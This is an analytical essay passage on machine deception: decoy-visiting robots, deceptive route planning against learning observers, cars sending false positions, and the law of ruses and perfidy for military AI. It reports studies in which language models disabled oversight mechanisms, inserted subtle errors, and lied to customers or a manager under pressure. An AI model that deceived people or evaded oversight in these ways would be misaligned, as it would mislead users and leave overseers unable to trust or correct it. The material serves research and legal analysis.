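The rule is worth using only if enough rivals are trusting. If the robot made no visits, every rival would succeed half the time. After one visit to an empty site, the robot does better than it would with no visits if more than 1/6 of its rivals are trusting. After two visits that share has to exceed 1/3, and after three, 1/2. A decoy that helps the robot in a brief encounter can therefore leave it worse off in a long one.

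A trusting rival with a good memory would also cause trouble if it had time for several raids. It would need only three wasted trips to rule out all the empty stores, even if it never worked out why the robot had visited them.

### Mixed strategies and equilibrium

The robot can visit sites without revealing anything about which are full only if a visited site is full half the time. Let q be the probability that the visited site is full. A rival that raids that site finds food with probability q. The other five sites contain 3 − q full stores on average, so a rival that picks one of them finds food with probability (3 − q)/5. Both probabilities are 1/2 when q = 1/2. For any other q, one of them is higher than 1/2, and the rival can choose that option.

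The following table gives the rival's chance of finding food after a single visit:

| | Rival raids the visited site | Rival raids one of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visits a full store | 1 | 2/5 |
| Robot visits an empty store | 0 | 3/5 |

Neither side can safely make the same choice every time. If the robot always visits empty stores, the rival should go elsewhere, but if the rival always goes elsewhere, the robot should visit full stores. Each side does best by choosing at random with carefully set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy.

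The robot should visit a full store half the time, and the rival should raid the visited site one time in six, as it would any other site. If the rival raided the visited site more often, the robot could gain by visiting only empty stores, and if less often, by visiting only full ones. These two strategies form an equilibrium, because neither side can improve its result by changing only its own strategy.

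The robot can achieve this over a long series of visits by choosing each destination at random from all six sites, regardless of what they hold. It must also stop for the same length of time at each, unlike the squirrel robot, which waited longer at fuller stores. The right proportion of visits to real stores depends on how many real stores and empty sites there are. In Shim and Arkin's laboratory, which had two real stores and three empty sites, it should be 2/5.

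Against a rival that reasons this well, decoy visits protect the robot's stores no better than staying away, because the rival's chance of success at equilibrium is 1/2 in both cases. Decoy visits do let the robot inspect its real stores without revealing them, but this is valuable only if inspection has some other benefit.

A robot should not use the equilibrium strategy against a rival it knows is trusting, because the rival would succeed half the time when the robot could stop it from ever succeeding. The advantage of the equilibrium strategy is that it guarantees a limit on how often any rival can succeed.

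### An observer that learns from each journey

Few opponents know the deceiver's rule from the start, but many could learn it. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues had a simulated vehicle make 400 journeys across a grid with five possible goals. On each journey, a neural network received roughly the first half of the route and estimated the probability of each goal. It then received the whole route and the true goal, and used them to adjust its estimates for later journeys. The vehicle also received the network's predictions.

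Planners with a fixed style of deception did well at first, because the observing network had trained only on honest routes. By the last journey, the network could recognise the true goal early in the route. A vehicle that changed its strategy after each journey also became less effective, because each new strategy was designed against the network as it was on the previous journey, and the network had since learned something new.

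Cao and colleagues' own planner adjusts after each journey too, but after every second one it also corrects the strategy from which those adjustments start, based on how the observer is likely to change the next time it learns. In the tests, the observer assigned the true goal a lower probability with this planner than with the other methods. The planner's routes were slightly longer and grew more varied over time, while the routes of the vehicle that only reacted stayed close together.

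They then added a pirate like the one in Nichols and colleagues' test, and tested vehicles and observers that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times. The pirate caught the vehicle more often when the vehicle and observer had met more times, whichever planner the vehicle used. The increase was slowest with the new planner, so adapting delayed the observer's progress but did not stop it.

Even this result depends on the vehicle learning what the adversary predicted after each trip, which a real adversary would be unlikely to reveal. Without that information, the vehicle could still look for a mixed strategy that is safe whatever the adversary has learned.

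### Two cars at a junction

An opponent may simply be another car on the road. *Deception for Advantage in Connected and Automated Vehicle Decision-Making Games* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies two automated cars that approach a junction without traffic lights from different roads. The cars can exchange their positions and decisions by radio. Each chooses once whether to keep its speed and pass or slow down and yield.

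Li and colleagues measure the payoffs in seconds. A car that passes while the other yields loses nothing. A car that yields has to wait until the other has driven clear of the junction. If the front car is g metres closer to the junction than the rear car, the delays are

front car yields: (L + l + g) / v

rear car yields: (L + l − g) / v

Here L is the width of the road, l is the length of a car and v is its speed. Li and colleagues use 10 metres, 5 metres and 40 kilometres per hour. They set the penalty for a collision risk at 10,000 seconds for each car, and the delay when both yield at 2 seconds. With a lead of 5 metres, the payoffs are as follows, with the front car's result first:

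| | Rear car passes | Rear car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Front car passes | −10,000, −10,000 | 0, −0.9 |
| Front car yields | −1.8, 0 | −2, −2 |

This is a version of Chicken. It has two equilibria without randomness, and in each, one car passes and the other yields. The total delay is 0.9 seconds if the front car passes and 1.8 seconds if the rear car does, so "first come, first served" is the better rule for traffic as a whole. In the mixed equilibrium, each car chooses at random, but the collision penalty is so large that each would pass only about one time in 5,000, and both would usually wait.

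The rear car does better in the equilibrium in which it passes, and it can bring that about with a false message. It can report that it has already decided to pass, which makes yielding the front car's only sensible choice. Or it can report a position slightly closer to the junction than its real one. Li and colleagues point out that a false position is harder to detect because it looks like ordinary measurement error. When the front car leads by 5 metres, a successful lie saves the rear car 0.9 seconds and delays the front car by 1.8 seconds.

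Wagner and Arkin's test would miss this opportunity. A collision would be so bad for both cars that their interests, as the test measures them, agree almost perfectly. Correspondence is very close to 1, so the test returns "false".

### How a small lie changes the decision

The front car is vulnerable because it has to be almost certain that it is ahead. In Li and colleagues' model, it can safely pass only if its probability of misjudging the other car is below

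(L + l + g) / (vR),

where R is the collision penalty. For two cars that are nearly level, this is about 0.014%, or one in 7,000. Above that level, a second equilibrium appears in which the front car yields, and Li and colleagues expect cautious cars to settle on it.

Honest communication helps the front car to pass. Each car's sensor has a typical error of 0.1 metres, and averaging two independent measurements reduces this to about 0.07 metres. In the simulation, the rear car lied by 0.2 metres, which moved the average by 0.1 metres in its favour.

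These settings allow a rough estimate of the lie's effect, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution and that only the rear car's position is uncertain. With a lead of 0.3 metres, the front car's chance of wrongly concluding that it was behind would be 0.13% using its own sensor, 0.001% with honest sharing and 0.23% when the rear car lied. Only honest sharing meets the 0.014% requirement, so the front car would yield in the other two cases. With a lead of 0.4 metres, it would pass in all three cases.

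Li and colleagues conclude that deception makes the junction work worse than having no communication. In this calculation, whether it does depends on the lead and the size of the lie. With a lead of 0.4 metres, the front car would make fewer mistakes with the false report than with its own sensor alone, because the false report comes with a second measurement. A larger lie would do damage over a wider range but would also be easier to spot.

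The more serious hazard arises when the lead is close to 15 metres. At that distance the rear car barely needs to yield, and a small error can lead both cars to enter the junction together. In the simulation, collisions at this distance were more likely with deception than with honest sharing. Li and colleagues ran 30 trials for each uncertain situation, so their collision rates are only rough estimates. They do not explain why lying to the front car should raise the risk at this distance, where the rear car's decision is the uncertain one.

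### When the other car stops believing

In the simulation, the front car is easy to deceive because it accepts the false position. Li and colleagues recognise that if connected cars always lied when it suited them, other cars would stop relying on their messages. Communication would become what game theorists call cheap talk, in which messages require no sacrifice or commitment from the sender. Each car would go back to using only its own sensors, and honest cars would lose the benefit of sharing information.

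Li and colleagues argue for this outcome but do not model it. They leave a signalling game to future work. In such a game, one side chooses a message and the other decides how much to believe it.

*Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (2018) had already analysed such a game for motorway lanes. Vehicles report to a roadside unit, which checks their messages because some vehicles may misreport to gain an advantage. Vehicles that send the same message also slow each other down, so a false message helps a vehicle less when more vehicles send it.

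*Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (2026) models a warning system for connected cars whose designer chooses how often it sends a signal. In this model, randomly withholding signals is no safer than the better of two fixed policies, always signaling and never signaling. The robot with six stores gains from randomness because the watcher is trying to exploit it, while the designer of a warning system wants the drivers to avoid accidents.

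### Route planning as a Bayesian game

Sending a false radio message takes almost no effort, but a vehicle that misleads through its movements has to take detours. In *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) calculate when those detours are worthwhile against a defender who expects deception.

The attacker travels across a map towards one of two goals. Only the attacker knows which goal is the true one, but both sides know how likely each is. For each unit of time the attacker spends moving, the defender adds one unit of defence to one of the goals and can't move it later. The attacker wants as little defence as possible at its true goal when it arrives. If the defender knew the true goal from the start, it would put every unit there, and the attacker's best choice would be the shortest route.

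This is a Bayesian game, in which one player has private information and the other has beliefs about it. Rostobaya and colleagues look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best reply to the other's, given its beliefs, and the defender derives its beliefs from the strategy the attacker actually uses. Earlier planners had to assume a model of how the observer interprets movement, but here the defender's interpretation is part of the solution.

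The defender's equilibrium strategy is surprisingly simple. It keeps track of c, the shortest distance to the likelier goal that the attacker has reached so far. After a move that takes time w, it defends the likelier goal with probability

(previous c − new c) / w

and otherwise defends the other goal. On a grid where each move takes one unit of time, it defends the likelier goal whenever the attacker gets closer to it than ever before.

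### A detour that works only on a trusting defender

The grid of city streets from the previous section shows what this strategy achieves. The two goals are six blocks up from the start and four blocks to the right or left. Suppose the goal on the right is the true one 60% of the time. A trusting defender assumes that the attacker prefers short routes and defends whichever goal seems more likely. The table shows how much defence the attacker finds at its true goal.

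| True goal | Route | Blocks | Trusting defender | Equilibrium defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60%) | Up, then right | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right (60%) | One block left, up, then right | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Left (40%) | Up, then left | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Left (40%) | One block right, up, then left | 12 | 4 | 5 |

An attacker heading right can halve the trusting defender's defence at its goal by first moving one block left. This detour doesn't help against the equilibrium defender, which adds a unit on the right each time the attacker gets closer to that goal than before, because the attacker must still cover the full 10 blocks of progress. Rostobaya and colleagues prove that on any map, an attacker going to the likelier goal faces on average at least as much defence as if the defender had known its destination, whatever route it takes.

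The attacker still benefits when it is heading for the less likely goal. If it drives straight up first, the defender spends six units on the right and has only four left for the true goal. Averaged over both goals, the defender puts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 units on the true goal, compared with 10 if it had known the goal. So even a fully rational defender loses 24% because it doesn't know where the attacker is going. The attacker causes that loss without a detour, by staying on the part of the map where the shortest routes to both goals overlap.

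An attacker that knew it faced the trusting defender could reduce the average to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 units. Much of the attacker's potential gain from deception in this example therefore depends on the defender's trust.

### Mixing direct and deceptive routes

On other maps, the attacker has to choose its route at random. An attacker bound for the less likely goal may want to take a deceptive route through places where the equilibrium defender divides its resources between the two goals. The defender has reason to divide them only if it considers both goals equally likely. If only attackers bound for the less likely goal used that route, the defender could infer their goal from it.

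An attacker bound for the likelier goal must therefore sometimes use the same route. With odds of 60:40, it does so with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Attackers bound for the likelier goal then use the route in 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of all attacks, as often as attackers bound for the other goal, so the defender's belief is 50:50. The robot with six stores applies the same principle when it visits full stores half the time.

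Rostobaya and colleagues tested these strategies on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles, again with odds of 60:40. The equilibrium defender placed an average of 11.4 units at the true goal, and a trusting defender facing the same attacker placed 11. The difference is small because this attacker was protecting itself against a rational defender and did not try to exploit a trusting one.

### When deception still pays

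The shape of the map largely determines whether the attacker can mislead a rational defender. In one of Rostobaya and colleagues' examples, the attacker does best by going directly to its goal, because it can't deceive the defender from where it starts. From another starting position, it gains by keeping either of two goals plausible for a while.

In tests on 20 × 20 grids, with 200 random maps for each of several obstacle densities, the attacker's average advantage fell as density rose, but it varied more from map to map. Obstacles increased the advantage when they kept the routes to the two goals together for longer, and reduced it when they forced the routes apart early.

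Against the equilibrium defender, keeping both goals plausible (which Masters and Sardina call "hiding the real") worked better than heading for the false goal ("showing the false"), and the equilibrium strategy worked better than either. An attacker that heads for the false goal loses time on a detour that a rational defender takes into account.

These results cover only two goals and a vehicle whose moves always succeed. They also require both sides to agree on the odds of each goal being the true one, which a real defender would have to estimate. In the street grid, a defender that believed the odds favoured the right-hand goal 60:40, when they were really 40:60, would place an average of 6.4 units at the true goal instead of 7.6.

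## Whether the machine itself deceives, and when deception is allowed

Bond and Robinson's definition covers all the deceivers described so far. Under the stricter definitions that some researchers use for people and apes, some of these robots do not deceive anyone, and only their builders do.

### Two stricter definitions

Shim and Arkin quote two other definitions of deception before adopting Bond and Robinson's. In 1992 the primatologist Frans de Waal defined deception as projecting, to one's own advantage, "an inaccurate or false image of knowledge, intentions, or motivations". In one of his examples, a chimpanzee pretended that its arm was stuck in the bars of its cage, then leapt on the zookeeper who came in to help.

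According to the psychologist Aldert Vrij (2001), deception requires a deliberate attempt, without warning, to make someone believe something the communicator considers untrue, whether or not the attempt succeeds. As Shim and Arkin quote him, the communicator must also be trying to gain at the other side's expense. This excludes lies meant to help the person deceived, such as placebos.

One way to apply these definitions is to see whether a machine would change its signal if the mark's information changed.

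| Machine | What chose the false signal | Predicts the mark's conclusion | Would change its signal if it learned that the mark's information had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel robot | Its designers | No | No |
| Hide-and-seek robot | The robot, from its designers' list | Yes | Yes |
| Evolved robots | Selection | No | Only over generations |
| Ornik and Topcu's robbers | The planner | Yes | Yes |

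The squirrel robot does not meet Vrij's definition of deception, because its program represents nothing about what the thief thinks. An orange ball on a post would start its decoy patrol just as a thief does. The robot might meet de Waal's definition on a loose reading, since its long stops give a false image of what it is guarding.

The hide-and-seek robot comes much closer to Vrij's definition, because it picks a signal that it predicts will send the seeker away from its real hiding place. If it learns that the seeker has a microphone but no camera, it makes a noise instead of leaving tracks. It may still not count as a deliberate attempt, because Wagner and Arkin wrote the rule that makes the robot try to give the seeker a false belief.

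The neural networks in Floreano and colleagues' robots do not predict how another robot will respond, and the robots have no plan. Those that only turned off their lights at the food also sent no false signal.

Route planners differ in whether they respond to an opponent's actual beliefs. Ornik and Topcu's robbers leave the bank when the cops guess correctly, so their movements depend directly on what the cops currently believe. Masters and Sardina's planner calculates an imaginary observer's belief from a formula and would plan the same route if nobody were watching. Both choose moves for the belief those moves should produce, which meets most of Vrij's definition.

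### Deception by function

The main reason for leaving intention out of the definition of deception is that it makes no difference to the opponent. A pilferer that drives to an empty site wastes the same time whether the squirrel robot predicted its beliefs or detected an orange ball. It also needs the same defence, which is to stop treating long stops as reliable evidence of food. And if deception required a model of the opponent, an engineer could make a deceptive robot honest by replacing the model with a simple trigger that produced the same behaviour.

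*AI Deception* follows this approach and formally defines a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. The receiver's belief conflicts with the sender's.

A decoy stop meets the first two conditions. The pilferer thinks there is food at the site, so it makes sense for it to drive there, and the trip gives the squirrel robot more time. The third condition requires the squirrel robot to have something like a belief, and its stored list of empty sites can serve as one.

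An evolved robot is harder to classify because it stores nothing about where the food is and has only its current sensor readings. The survey's informal summary avoids this problem by comparing the receiver's belief with reality instead of with the sender's belief, so it works better than the formal definition for machines this simple.

### Deception by the designer

The opposing view is that the machine only carries out someone else's deception. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives the example of a person who reads a misleading script aloud as instructed. The listener may form a false belief, but the strategy came from the script.

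Shim and Arkin scripted the squirrel robot's behaviour. They chose the empty sites, the waiting time and the colour that starts the patrol, and they also programmed the pilferer. People do not usually say that an inflatable tank deceives a pilot, and on this view the squirrel robot does not deceive either, because it is only a moving dummy.

Even Bond and Robinson's definition is hard to apply here, because it requires the false signal to tend to benefit the communicator. A squirrel that loses its nuts may go hungry, but a robot that loses the yellow objects its designers call food is no worse off. The evolved robots more plausibly benefit, since those that scored well passed on their genomes. So the robots with the most at stake have no model of their rivals, while the hide-and-seek robot has a detailed model but nothing to lose.

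Designers contribute less to a deception when they supply the aim and the means of pursuing it, but the machine selects the false signal. Savas and colleagues did not pick the detours that their linear program produced. Wagner's card-playing robot had no explicit model of lying and lied because of its payoffs. In such cases it is reasonable to say that the machine deceives, as long as this does not imply that it wanted to. The squirrel robot's designers supplied everything except the order of the stops, so calling that robot a deceiver is only a convenient description of its behaviour.

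### Language models under pressure

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text and then adjust its behaviour with feedback, usually without programming in a particular trick. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that some models have nevertheless adopted deception as a means to other goals. It cites tests in which models including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet disabled oversight mechanisms and introduced subtle errors into their outputs, although nobody had trained them to deceive.

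A false statement may also be a mistake, so researchers need to establish what the model knew. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this with a test based on customer service. Each of 18 models first answered a neutral question about whether a customer was owed something, such as a refund. If the model answered correctly, it then dealt with a simulated customer. The model was privately pressured to protect the company's money, but was not told to lie.

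On average, the models made false claims in about a quarter of these conversations, and in about 69% when the instructions told them to deny what the customer was owed and give a false explanation. The models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made no false claims in either condition. With customers who started out distrustful, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of conversations under pressure alone and 88% under instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in more than half even without an instruction.

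The knowledge check confirms only that a model has correct information about what the customer is owed, so a fee or deadline that the model invents may still be a mistake.

Shkolnikov tested what causes such answers in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each played a trading system that had acted on an inside tip and then had to tell its manager whether it had received non-public information. When the prompt said the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for a false denial was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. By this measure, the models resemble the hide-and-seek robot more than the squirrel robot. However, the effect depended heavily on the wording of the question: it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 points and 1 point when it was framed negatively.

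This sensitivity does not show where the strategy came from. In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a reason to hide the tip. Adding explicit instructions on how to hide it raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, so the goal and reason alone did not produce the full effect. A model given no tactic may still have learned one from human writing.

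Shkolnikov concludes that no experiment has yet shown that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself. The figures come from a single-author preprint on two models, but the argument does not depend on their exact values. It also applies to the customer-service test, where the models lied to serve a company interest that the experimenters had given them. In Wagner's card game, too, the machine deceived in pursuit of a goal it had been given.

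The evolved robots show that selection for a high score can produce signals that hide or misstate the truth without any plan to deceive, so misleading output from a trained model does not by itself prove that the model planned to deceive. Researchers can also check a test for deception on robots whose programs they can read, by seeing whether it distinguishes the squirrel robot from the hide-and-seek robot.

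But the robots provide little evidence about how often language models mislead or why. The squirrel robot can deceive in only one way and cannot adapt that method to a refund dispute. A language model was trained on text describing many kinds of deception and can combine them in situations its developers never considered.

### Ruses and perfidy

The laws of war allow most deception between enemies. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) calls military deception a long-established and legitimate method of warfare, subject to narrow prohibitions. *Deception (Rules 57–65)*, a chapter of the Red Cross study of customary law, states in Rule 57 that ruses of war are lawful if they break no other rule of humanitarian law.

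The main prohibition is in Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It bans killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. An act is perfidious if it leads the adversary to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, and the deceiver intends to betray that confidence. Examples in the article include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. It permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

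Whether a deception is a ruse or perfidy depends on what it exploits, not on how convincing or harmful it is. A ruse exploits the enemy's military judgement, while perfidy exploits the enemy's willingness to obey the law. If soldiers could not trust a white flag, they would have a strong reason to shoot people who were trying to surrender.

Some states dispute how far the ban extends. The United States, which has not joined the protocol, says in its military manual that inviting false confidence to capture enemy personnel may be lawful, according to *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. The principle also applies in civil wars. In a 1972 case included in a Case Matrix Network legal collection, Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not pretend to be civilians while fighting.

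A decoy patrol is a ruse. The robot stops at an empty site to suggest that supplies are there, and no law requires the enemy to leave military supplies alone. It would still be a ruse if soldiers were waiting at the site to ambush whoever came, but not if the robot marked the site as a field hospital so that the enemy would approach without expecting an attack.

Dummy vehicles are decoys, which Article 37 expressly allows, so McEneaney and Singh's Red may display any number of false tanks. It makes no difference that the dummies fool a computer, since *Is Wearing These Sunglasses an Attack?* treats countermeasures against an enemy's AI as generally lawful ruses. If a dummy tank draws fire towards a village, the attacker must still distinguish civilians from military targets and take precautions. A decoy drone that looks like a bomber on radar is also a ruse, but one that broadcasts an airliner's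 identity to get close enough to kill people is feigning civilian status.

### A robot convoy with medical codes

The third case is a robot that poses as a medical unit. Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe one in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. In their example, a convoy of uncrewed vehicles transmits humanitarian codes and moves like an evacuation. The enemy's surveillance system classifies it as medical, so a second system withholds fire. Minutes later the convoy launches armed drones, which kill or injure people on the other side.

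This would plainly be perfidy if a human lookout had been deceived, but no person saw the convoy and trusted it. Article 37 refers to "confidence" and to what an adversary believes. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) notes that lawyers have generally understood such terms to require a conscious mind. On that reading, a side could imitate ambulances freely as long as it fooled only machines.

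In the Lieber Institute article, White, Kwik and Velenczei reject this result and propose a functional reading, under which a system relies on a signal if it holds its fire because it has classified the signal as protected. Otherwise, an enemy could legally exploit weapons programmed to respect medical signals, and armies would have a reason to make their weapons ignore such signals. This seems the better reading because it protects the people who depend on the signals. However, it stretches words written about people, and an accused officer could object that no adversary believed anything.

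The proposal applies the functional view to the party being deceived but not to the deceiver. White and his co-authors look for intent in the people who design, deploy or direct the machine, and do not think the law needs to decide whether the machine itself can form an intention.

Posing as a medical unit can be unlawful even when nobody gets hurt. Article 38 separately prohibits improper use of the red cross and other protective emblems, so displaying a red cross on a robot merely to protect its supplies is unlawful.

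### Arkin and his critics

Arkin's group faced objections soon after the hide-and-seek study appeared. Arkin reports in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* that *Time* named the work among the top 50 inventions of 2010, while a writer for *New York* magazine called it a "stunning display of hubris" and another for *Wired* suggested that the researchers had made "a terrible, terrible mistake".

These remarks express alarm but give little argument. The robot could only knock over markers and hide, and CBS News' *Researchers Report Teaching Robots to Lie* reports Wagner's view that social robots would rarely need to deceive. That is a weak safeguard, because other people would decide how to use the methods.

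Arkin himself raises a more serious objection when he asks how anyone could ensure that deceptive robots stay in military use. In his 2012 overview, he warns that "leakage" of the research into other fields could cause significant ethical concerns. Wagner and Arkin's situation test would not prevent this, because it measures dependence and conflict of interest, not whether the mark is an enemy. For example, when a company wants to keep money it owes a customer, its outcome depends on what the customer does and their interests conflict, so the test could easily return "true".

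Deception can also be opposed on principle, and Arkin acknowledges that Kant's theory treats lying as fundamentally wrong. On a utilitarian view, which judges actions by their results, he thinks deception could be valuable for calming a panicking victim or managing a patient with dementia. He adds that the intention in such cases is good even under a duty-based theory. Kant would not have accepted that defence, since he argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. A critic could therefore accept all the benefits Arkin describes and still object. The objection has less force against decoys in war, where neither side expects the other to be honest except about legally protected signals.

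Arkin's last worry is that people may become unable to trust their own devices. Restricting deception to opponents would only partly address this, because owners would still have to rely on the robot, or on whoever programmed it, to identify its opponents correctly.

Arkin does not say whether robot deception is justified. He writes that researchers had "absolutely no guidelines", suggests that roboticists or outside bodies might need to impose some, and calls for public discussion. His claim is overstated for war, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions had prohibited perfidy since 1977. He quotes Sun Tzu and Machiavelli in favour of military deception but does not mention this prohibition. His complaint is stronger for robots that deal with patients, customers and the public.

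### Who answers for a planner's choice

Suppose a planner has to get armed drones past an enemy's defences and can give them any of ten false radio identities. Half get through if they pose as larger military aircraft, and 95% if they pose as medical aircraft. A planner that maximises the number of drones arriving will choose the medical identity, although nothing in its calculation represents what "medical" means.

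If the drones then kill people, humans are still responsible for the choice. An engineer who put the medical identity on the list so that drones could exploit it intended the betrayal, and so did a commander who knew about it and approved the attack. An operator who did not know what was on the list did not intend it, but may have been careless. The planner could only select from options that people had supplied, so its calculation excuses none of them.

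The best precaution is to leave protected identities out of the options the machine can choose from. In Savas and colleagues' linear program, for example, a designer could prohibit an action by fixing its expected number of uses at zero. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. For a deceptive planner, that check should cover every signal the planner can send.

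Responsibility is less clear when a system develops the deception by itself. In the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), Kwik and Adriaan Wiese consider a program that defends a military network and learns by trial and error to reduce successful attacks. It learns that attackers tend to leave the Red Cross alone, so it disguises the network as a Red Cross system. Nobody told it to do this or expected it to.

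Perfidy requires intent, so Article 37 would probably not apply without it. A purely defensive disguise also would not kill, injure or capture anyone, as Article 37 requires. Article 38 is stricter. Kwik and Wiese's initial assessment is that the ban on misusing emblems is absolute, so misuse would be a breach even if the operators failed to foresee it. The breach would not establish which individual, if any, deserves punishment. It is also unsettled whether digital identifiers such as domain names and network addresses count as emblems. Kwik and Wiese recommend using supervised training to limit what such programs can imitate, and giving protected organisations digital emblems that are hard to forge. The Red Cross has begun testing a digital emblem.

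White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what standard of foresight or recklessness should apply when a learning system arrives at perfidy by itself. They also expect problems of proof, since a state could claim that a planned deception was an accident of learning. An investigator who recovered the induced matrix from Wagner and Arkin's algorithm could see what the deception was for, but a neural network that had learned the same deception would leave only its connection strengths as evidence. The investigator would then need the network's training goals and test records to find out whether anyone had foreseen the deception.
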